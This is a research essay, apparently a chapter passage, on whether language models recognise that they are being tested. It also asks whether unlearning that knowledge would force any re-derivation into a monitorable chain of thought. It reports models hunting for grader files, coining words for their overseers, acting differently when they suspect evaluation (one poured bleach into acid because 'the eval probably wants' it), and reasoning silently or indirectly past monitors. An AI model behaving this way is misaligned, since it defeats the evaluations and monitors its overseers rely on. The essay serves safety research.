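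During OpenAI's training of o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, which gives some idea of what a model learns this way. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, where only broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased, so the model had not simply begun to mention alignment tests everywhere. OpenAI reports that this broader reasoning also increased in more recent training runs.

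In one of the alignment tests, the prompt tells the model that it is being evaluated and that a score above a threshold will stop its deployment. OpenAI compared this with a version in which a score below the threshold stops it. As training went on, the model reasoned much more about the evaluation in the first version, but not in the second. It had the same information about being evaluated in both, so besides knowing that tests exist, it may have learned when thinking about them is useful, which a developer can't remove by deleting documents.

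The model also developed its own vocabulary for whatever was judging it from outside the scenario. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" rarely appeared in its reasoning at first, but it later used them more often and increasingly in this sense. OpenAI's researchers noticed this only after reading many transcripts. A forget set made from articles about AI evaluation probably wouldn't use the words this way, so unlearning might leave this part of the model's knowledge intact.

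The model's searches for a grader also seem to come from practice. According to Hobbhahn, it looked for a file called grader.py, or for the definition of a function that scores a submission. A model could learn from public code that such files exist, but a habit of looking for them during an unrelated task more probably comes from training in which finding out about the grader helped.

The cases where the model wrote that it remembered earlier tasks are less clear. For example, it wrote that it had seen tasks in which ChatGPT must choose between being honest and misreporting something. This could be a real memory of a training task, in which case graded training would be teaching the model about particular tests, the kind of testing knowledge that seemed easiest to remove. However, this stage of training included no alignment tests. The model might have read about such a test in pretraining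 or been given one at another stage. The memory might also be false, since OpenAI warns that some of the "similar tasks" in the model's reasoning may be hallucinations.

A developer could wait and remove the knowledge after the graded training. OpenAI's figures for o3 show that later training can work unevenly, although that training was for safety and alignment, not unlearning. The table gives the percentage of responses that included reasoning about graders or oversight, both near the end of capability training and in the released model.

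| Alignment test | Before later training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 |
| A question test where a high score prevents deployment | 23.5 | 54.5 |
| A task with a temptation to falsify logs | 54.9 | 2.7 |

Only the log task looks like a success, and OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped this reasoning there or just stopped writing it down. Even if a method worked on all three tasks, its effect would last only until the next round of graded training. Developers who keep improving a model after release would have to repeat the removal after each round and check that it had worked.

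### Larger models

Awareness also seems to grow with the size of the model. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They looked for a direction in each model's activations that separated tests from real use, and tried it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Their measure was the distance from guessing,

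d = |AUROC − 0.5|

where AUROC is the score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They report that d follows a power law, which means that each doubling of a model's size multiplies d by roughly the same factor.

The law can't continue indefinitely, because d can't exceed 0.5. It also depends on some debatable choices. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, whose smaller versions showed unusually strong awareness and whose scores didn't rise with size. They argued that these models had probably seen some benchmarks in training. Excluding them may help isolate the effect of size, but a model that recognises a test because it has seen it before is also aware of the test. The largest Gemma model didn't fit its own family's trend, and one GPT-OSS model's score changed a lot with the prompt format.

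They also took the best result across each model's layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, but it should make us less confident of the trend's exact shape.

Even if the trend is real, it could come from memory or from inference, because a larger model remembers more of what it has read and is also better at drawing inferences. Removing text about testing would become more worthwhile as models grow if memory explains the trend, and less worthwhile if inference does. Repeating Chaudhary and colleagues' study with models that had never read about testing could separate the two explanations, but such models would be expensive to train at the larger sizes.

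A model's size also seems to predict poorly how often it mentions tests. Of the six models Heidari and colleagues compared, the one with 49 billion parameters mentioned tests least often, in 0.17 per cent of responses.

### Chat questions and robot arms

If a model infers from cues that it is being tested, its awareness should change with the test even when its weights stay the same. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) illustrates this with eleven laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous. In one, a robot is told to make a buffer solution from two stock bottles, which turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task has six versions, from the simplest, where the model answers a chat question about an imagined robot, to the most realistic, where it controls a simulated robot arm step by step.

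In early versions of the benchmark, models that met the hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks from the same shift before each dangerous one. In the final benchmark, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes, where the model gives one answer, and 6 per cent of closed-loop episodes, where it acts and sees the results. The models seldom mentioned that the robot's surroundings were simulated, although the images did not look like photographs.

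No knowledge had been removed from the models' weights, so the fall from 19 to 6 per cent must come from the set-up. This fits the view that changing the test can do some of what removal is meant to do. But part of the fall may have occurred because models in the closed-loop versions did not see their own earlier reasoning from one step to the next. A model that grew slightly suspicious at each step would have had to start again every time, so its suspicion might never have become strong enough to mention. Many systems in real use let a model keep its notes, so the fall might be smaller there.

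Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the rest. Alt suggests that if this holds more generally, tests in simulation will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

However, the gap could appear even if suspicion had no effect at all. DeepSeek was much safer in chat than with a robot arm, and suspicion in general was more common in the single-turn versions. Suppose a model behaves as follows, with invented percentages but the benchmark's real number of episodes per model:

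| Version | Episodes | Suspects a test | Acts unsafely, whether or not it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 440 | 25% | 20% |
| Closed-loop | 220 | 5% | 70% |

The model suspects a test in 110 single-turn episodes and 11 closed-loop ones. It acts unsafely in about 30 of these 121 episodes (25 per cent) and about 212 of the other 539 (39 per cent). These are almost exactly the figures for DeepSeek, even though suspicion has no effect on the model's behaviour in this example. If the published comparison combines all six versions, as it seems to, it is weak evidence that suspicion made DeepSeek behave better. Comparing episodes of the same task in the same version would be more convincing.

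Alt also found cases where a model suspected it was being tested but still acted unsafely. In one run of the buffer task, DeepSeek reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured the bleach into the acid.

The Claude model's reasoning summaries showed no sign of suspicion, and the GPT models returned too little reasoning to judge. The 19 and 6 per cent figures are therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial models.

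### Two measurement biases

An experimenter who did remove a model's testing knowledge would need a reliable way to measure what was left, and the usual methods can be wrong by enough to produce a false result. EvalDetectBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, shows a model transcripts of tests and real conversations and asks closed questions about each, such as whether the exchange serves a real need or measures the model's performance. The model's score for a transcript is the share of questions on which it says "test":

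P(eval) = (1/K) Σ vₖ

Here K is the number of questions, and vₖ is 1 if the answer to question k is "test" and 0 otherwise.

One bias comes from the choice of questions. A set that works well for one model can work badly for another, and Li and colleagues found that using the wrong set could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of their twelve models.

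If a developer chooses questions that suit the original model and reuses them after unlearning, a fall in AUROC from, say, 0.85 to 0.78 may not show that removal worked. It could mean only that the questions no longer suit the model. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions from a list of 20 for each model separately. A developer would have to do the same for the original and the unlearned model.

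The other bias comes from which model wrote the AI's side of the real conversations. Li and colleagues had six models judge conversations with each of the six. Every judge rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. Which model wrote the responses accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would account for none. This was enough to change which models ranked as most aware. Having the judge rewrite up to the last nine messages did not remove the bias, so Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations with models from the judge's own family.

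EvalDetectBench scores could also mislead someone studying removal, because the benchmark collects new test transcripts from each model it measures. If unlearning makes a model write more clumsily, its test transcripts may become easier or harder to tell from real conversations. Its score could then rise or fall even though its knowledge of testing hasn't changed. A developer could check for this by having the original and the unlearned model each judge both sets of transcripts.

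Neither correction helps if a model gives false answers about what it recognises. Li and colleagues assume that models answer honestly, and say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this.

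## Whether re-derivation would show in the model's reasoning

Some supporters of removal accept the risk that a model could work out again that it is being tested, because they expect it to do so in its chain of thought, where a monitor would catch it. This expectation holds only if the inference takes more steps than the model can complete internally and the chain of thought reflects the steps the model takes.

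### How many steps a model can take without writing

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes activations through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes how this lets a model make an inference in stages. In the question about Louis Joseph's continent, early layers can find France and later layers can find Europe. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can take this way. For a longer inference, it has to write down an intermediate result and use it when producing later tokens, and a monitor can read that result.

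*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that they couldn't have memorised the answers. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one of the two was real. A model working out that it is being tested would rely mostly on real facts learned in pretraining, such as the fact that companies check their products, so the failures are weak evidence that it would have to write out its reasoning.

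Models have also become better at combining facts. A later test used only real facts, in questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34 per cent of the three-step questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance with four steps. The experimenter had no direct way to switch off Gemini's reasoning, so its scores may be too high.

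Gemini's prompts also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Gemini scored only 46 per cent on the two-step questions. The numbers have nothing to do with Tesla or the elements, so a model can apparently use extra text to do reasoning that the text doesn't contain. A long chain of thought about something else might help in the same way.

How many steps does "I am being tested" take? Getting there from "this scene looks staged", by way of "organisations stage scenes to check their products" and "I am a product", takes about three. But separate cues don't have to form a chain. In the example of the office assistant, each cue multiplied the odds of a test, which is the same as adding logarithms:

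log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log r₁ + log r₂ + log r₃

A model can pick up the three cues in parallel and add them up, which takes fewer successive steps than a chain of three inferences. So a scene full of obvious cues could make the model very suspicious even if it writes out no reasoning. Noticing that one email refers to a meeting that another email cancelled would take more steps.

The model may also have done some of the reasoning during training, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with Paris in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment. If it had already concluded that organisations test systems like itself, it would need fewer reasoning steps when it read the prompt.

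### A model that adds type hints in tests

Hua and colleagues trained a model that other researchers can use to measure unstated awareness of being tested. Its training documents said that models like it add type hints to their code in tests but not in real use, and that a fictional company called Wood Labs evaluates AI systems. If the model adds more type hints when a prompt suggests a test, it has probably recognised the test, even if it doesn't mention it.

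In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua gave this model coding questions with its reasoning on or off, and varied how strongly the system prompt and the user's message suggested a test. Even with reasoning off, the model used more type hints when the prompts suggested a test, most clearly when both did so explicitly. Steering also raised or lowered its use of type hints, with reasoning on or off.

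But written reasoning still made a difference. In some prompts, Kroiz and colleagues told the model to determine whether it was in evaluation or deployment and respond accordingly. This instruction barely changed the average use of type hints when reasoning was off, but the difference from the baseline was 35 per cent when it was on.

The model often reasoned even when told not to, so the researchers had to discard 17 per cent of the no-reasoning responses in the main comparison and 60 per cent in the comparison of instructions. The remaining responses may have come from easier questions or more obvious prompts, which makes the second comparison especially uncertain.

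Kroiz and colleagues also tried to find out when the awareness arose. They took a chain of thought in which the model had mentioned a test, restarted it 50 times from each of seven points, and counted how often the new versions mentioned one. When the user's message suggested a test, even versions restarted early often mentioned it. In another example, where the only hint of a test was the system prompt's reference to Wood Labs, versions restarted before the first mention usually didn't. Perhaps the model needed to write out its reasoning to get from the company's name to the conclusion, but this is only one example of each kind.

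A later experiment, on a more fully trained version of the same model, compared short and long inferences more directly. When the prompt only mentioned Wood Labs, the model had to recall that the company runs tests and then that tests call for type hints. With reasoning on, it used type hints in 14 per cent of its answers, compared with 6 per cent when nothing suggested a test, but this gap disappeared when reasoning was off. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, a gap remained even without reasoning, with type hints in 15 per cent of answers compared with 6 per cent.

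Supporters of removal would hope for this result, since the model needed to write out its reasoning only for the longer inference. But the gaps are small, and the model is based on Llama 3.3, which is now old. A newer model might manage both steps without writing them out.

### Three routes from a test to a changed answer

A researcher on the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a simpler version of the model. This version had read that evaluators prefer professional code with type hints, while ordinary users prefer minimal code. The prompts stated explicitly that the model was being evaluated or that it was deployed, and a monitor checked its reasoning for mentions of a test.

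When the model reasoned before answering, it used type hints in about 70 per cent of its answers in tests and 12 per cent in deployment, and it explicitly mentioned the test in nearly all of the extra cases. When the researcher told it to answer immediately, the figures were about 25 and 11 per cent, and it almost never mentioned the test. The test prompt raised the use of type hints by about 58 percentage points with reasoning and 14 without, so the model could produce about a quarter of the effect without written reasoning. The researcher hadn't expected the model to mention the test so often when it reasoned, and had thought it might reason about the coding problem instead.

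The researcher then regenerated each response that mentioned a test until the mention disappeared, giving up after 20 attempts. About half of the new responses still had type hints. This implies that around 40 per cent of all responses would have type hints, more than when the model didn't reason at all, so the reasoning still affected the code even without mentioning a test. For example, the model might write about "professional coding standards" because it had recognised a test.

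The researcher therefore distinguishes three ways a test can change the model's answer: through explicit reasoning about the test, through indirect reasoning that never mentions it, or without any written reasoning. The table gives rough estimates of how many percentage points each contributes to the use of type hints in tests.

| Condition | Explicit reasoning | Indirect reasoning | No written reasoning | Would happen anyway |
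|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons freely | 60 | – | – | 10 |
| Mentions of a test regenerated | – | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Model answers immediately | – | – | 15 | 10 |

The split in the middle row assumes that the silent route contributes as much when the model writes as when it doesn't. The researcher therefore assigned the silent route the 15 points from the bottom row and attributed the rest to indirect reasoning. The silent route could contribute more than 15 points if a model can use irrelevant text for hidden computation, as the test with the numbers suggests.

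Indirect reasoning would be a problem for a monitor even if every word were readable. A sentence about professional standards is ordinary in a chain of thought about code, and a monitor that looks for mentions of a test would not flag it.

These results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompts, since most of the other wordings the researcher tried produced much less awareness, stated or unstated. Adding type hints is a very simple task, and a model that had to decide how to behave in a complicated scenario might need to write out more of its reasoning.

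### Reading recognition from activations

If a model can recognise a test without writing about it, an overseer could look for the recognition in its activations. Nguyen and colleagues built probes by asking the model whether it knew it was being evaluated and comparing its activations for the answers "yes" and "no". They trained a probe on each of six sets of examples at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in all. The best were at layers 23 and 24. If these probes detect real awareness, the model has more than 50 layers left in which to use it before producing a word.

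They applied one of these probes to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classed as tests 100 per cent of the prompts about insider trading, 94 per cent of those about deliberate underperformance and 81 per cent of those involving role-play. For the fourth set, which had shorter and more realistic prompts, the figure was 37 per cent.

The probe may have detected a cue, though, rather than the model's conclusion that it was being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* points out that benchmark questions tend to share a format, and partly separates the format of prompts from whether they came from tests. Probes responded overwhelmingly to the format and didn't generalise across free-form prompts. Recognising a test-like format could help a model work out that it is being tested, but a model could recognise the format without drawing that conclusion.

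Probes are also poor predictors of what a model will say. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with a judge's ratings of how much each response showed awareness of being tested. Across six models, the correlation never exceeded 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the models it was no higher than for a random direction. However, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and every prompt came from the same honesty benchmark, so there was little variation for a probe to predict.

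Studies of models trained to react to tests differ on how well probes work when the model doesn't mention a test. Montoya and colleagues trained probes on examples unrelated to coding, then applied them to coding responses with mentions of a test removed. The probes' AUROC was 0.81 for the Nemotron model and 0.71 for the Qwen model. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict when their model would add its section sign, and their best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. The best reading from the Jacobian lens scored 0.72.

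The two studies may differ because Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect what the model concluded about a prompt, which is harder than detecting which kind of prompt it received. Their probes scored highest just before the model began its reasoning, which hints that it had already partly reached a conclusion. But they compared many probes and positions, so some high scores could be luck.

### Why these models are an imperfect guide

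Researchers had not removed knowledge of testing from any of these models, and they had given some of them more of it. Donnelly and colleagues trained their model on about 90 million tokens of documents about a fictional family of models that mark their answers in tests. These experiments, like the steering in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, show that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. They do not show that re-derivation after removal would also go unmentioned.

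A model that had lost this knowledge would probably need more steps to conclude that it was being tested, which should make it more likely to write some of them down. The UK AISI researcher raises the possibility that the trained models wrote about tests unusually often because their training documents drew attention to tests. If so, an ordinary model would write about tests less.

Unlearning could make the model's reasoning less revealing. Gradient ascent on text about AI testing lowers the probability of sentences like "this may be an evaluation", which monitors look for. The model might then be less likely to write that it is being tested, but just as able to conclude it. Filtering such text out of the training data doesn't penalise those words, but a model that had never read them in this sense might use its own, as o3 did with "watchers" and "scoreboard".

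Later training could also teach a model to act on an inference without writing it down. The experiment that compared short and long inferences included a second model, which its developers had trained to flatter anyone who might be testing it, even with its reasoning off. The experimenters trained both models not to mention tests in their reasoning. The first model stopped adding extra type hints in tests, while the second still flattered in 86 to 89 per cent of its answers. If removal forced a model to reason its way to the conclusion each time, it might at first behave like the first model, but long practice on graded tasks might make it behave more like the second.

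### The reasoning of frontier models

In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It bases this largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

Changes to the design of models could also let them work out more before writing. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes activations through the same layers more than once. The safety researchers it quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque.

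If a model's reasoning is readable, its developer could monitor it for re-derivation, but outside evaluators often couldn't because they don't have access to it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found very few mentions of a test in the output of frontier models. They treat the result as a lower bound, partly because a model may recognize a test without saying so, but perhaps more because most of the companies give outsiders only summaries of the reasoning or none at all.

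### An experiment on visibility

An experiment could settle much of this by removing a model's knowledge of AI testing and varying how many steps it needs to conclude that it is being tested. The prompts might look like this:

| Steps needed | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| None | A statement that this is a test of the model |
| One | A statement that someone invented the situation to check the software handling it |
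| Two | A mention that the office belongs to a firm that checks other companies' software |
| Three or more | Emails that contradict one another in ways that suggest an invented office |

The experimenter would pair each prompt with an otherwise identical prompt that lacks the clue, and give both to the original model and to the model without the knowledge, with reasoning on and off. A third condition would replace the reasoning with irrelevant text, to check whether the model was using its chain of thought for something the words didn't express.

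The experimenter would also need a sign of recognition, like the type hints, that doesn't depend on the model's statements. They could teach the model to add a mark whenever a scene is staged, using only examples about people, such as fire drills and mock exams, and then see whether it applied the mark to its own situation. Teaching it to add type hints in AI tests would restore the knowledge the experimenter had just removed. They could also train probes on the examples about people, in both exam-like and free-form prompts, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the format.

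If supporters of removal are right, the model without the knowledge should mark prompts that need two or more steps only when it can reason in writing, and the reason for the mark should nearly always appear in that reasoning. If they are wrong, the model should mark those prompts even with reasoning off, or with no mention of anything staged in its reasoning. A probe that detected recognition before the first written word would also suggest that they are wrong, but a probe that found nothing would prove little, because probes predicted the section sign poorly.

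The experimenter should repeat the test on models of different ages and sizes, because the number of reasoning steps a model can take without writing them out seems to be rising. If they removed the knowledge by unlearning, they would first have to use retraining to check that it was gone. Otherwise, a model that succeeded without writing out its reasoning could be remembering the knowledge instead of re-deriving it.
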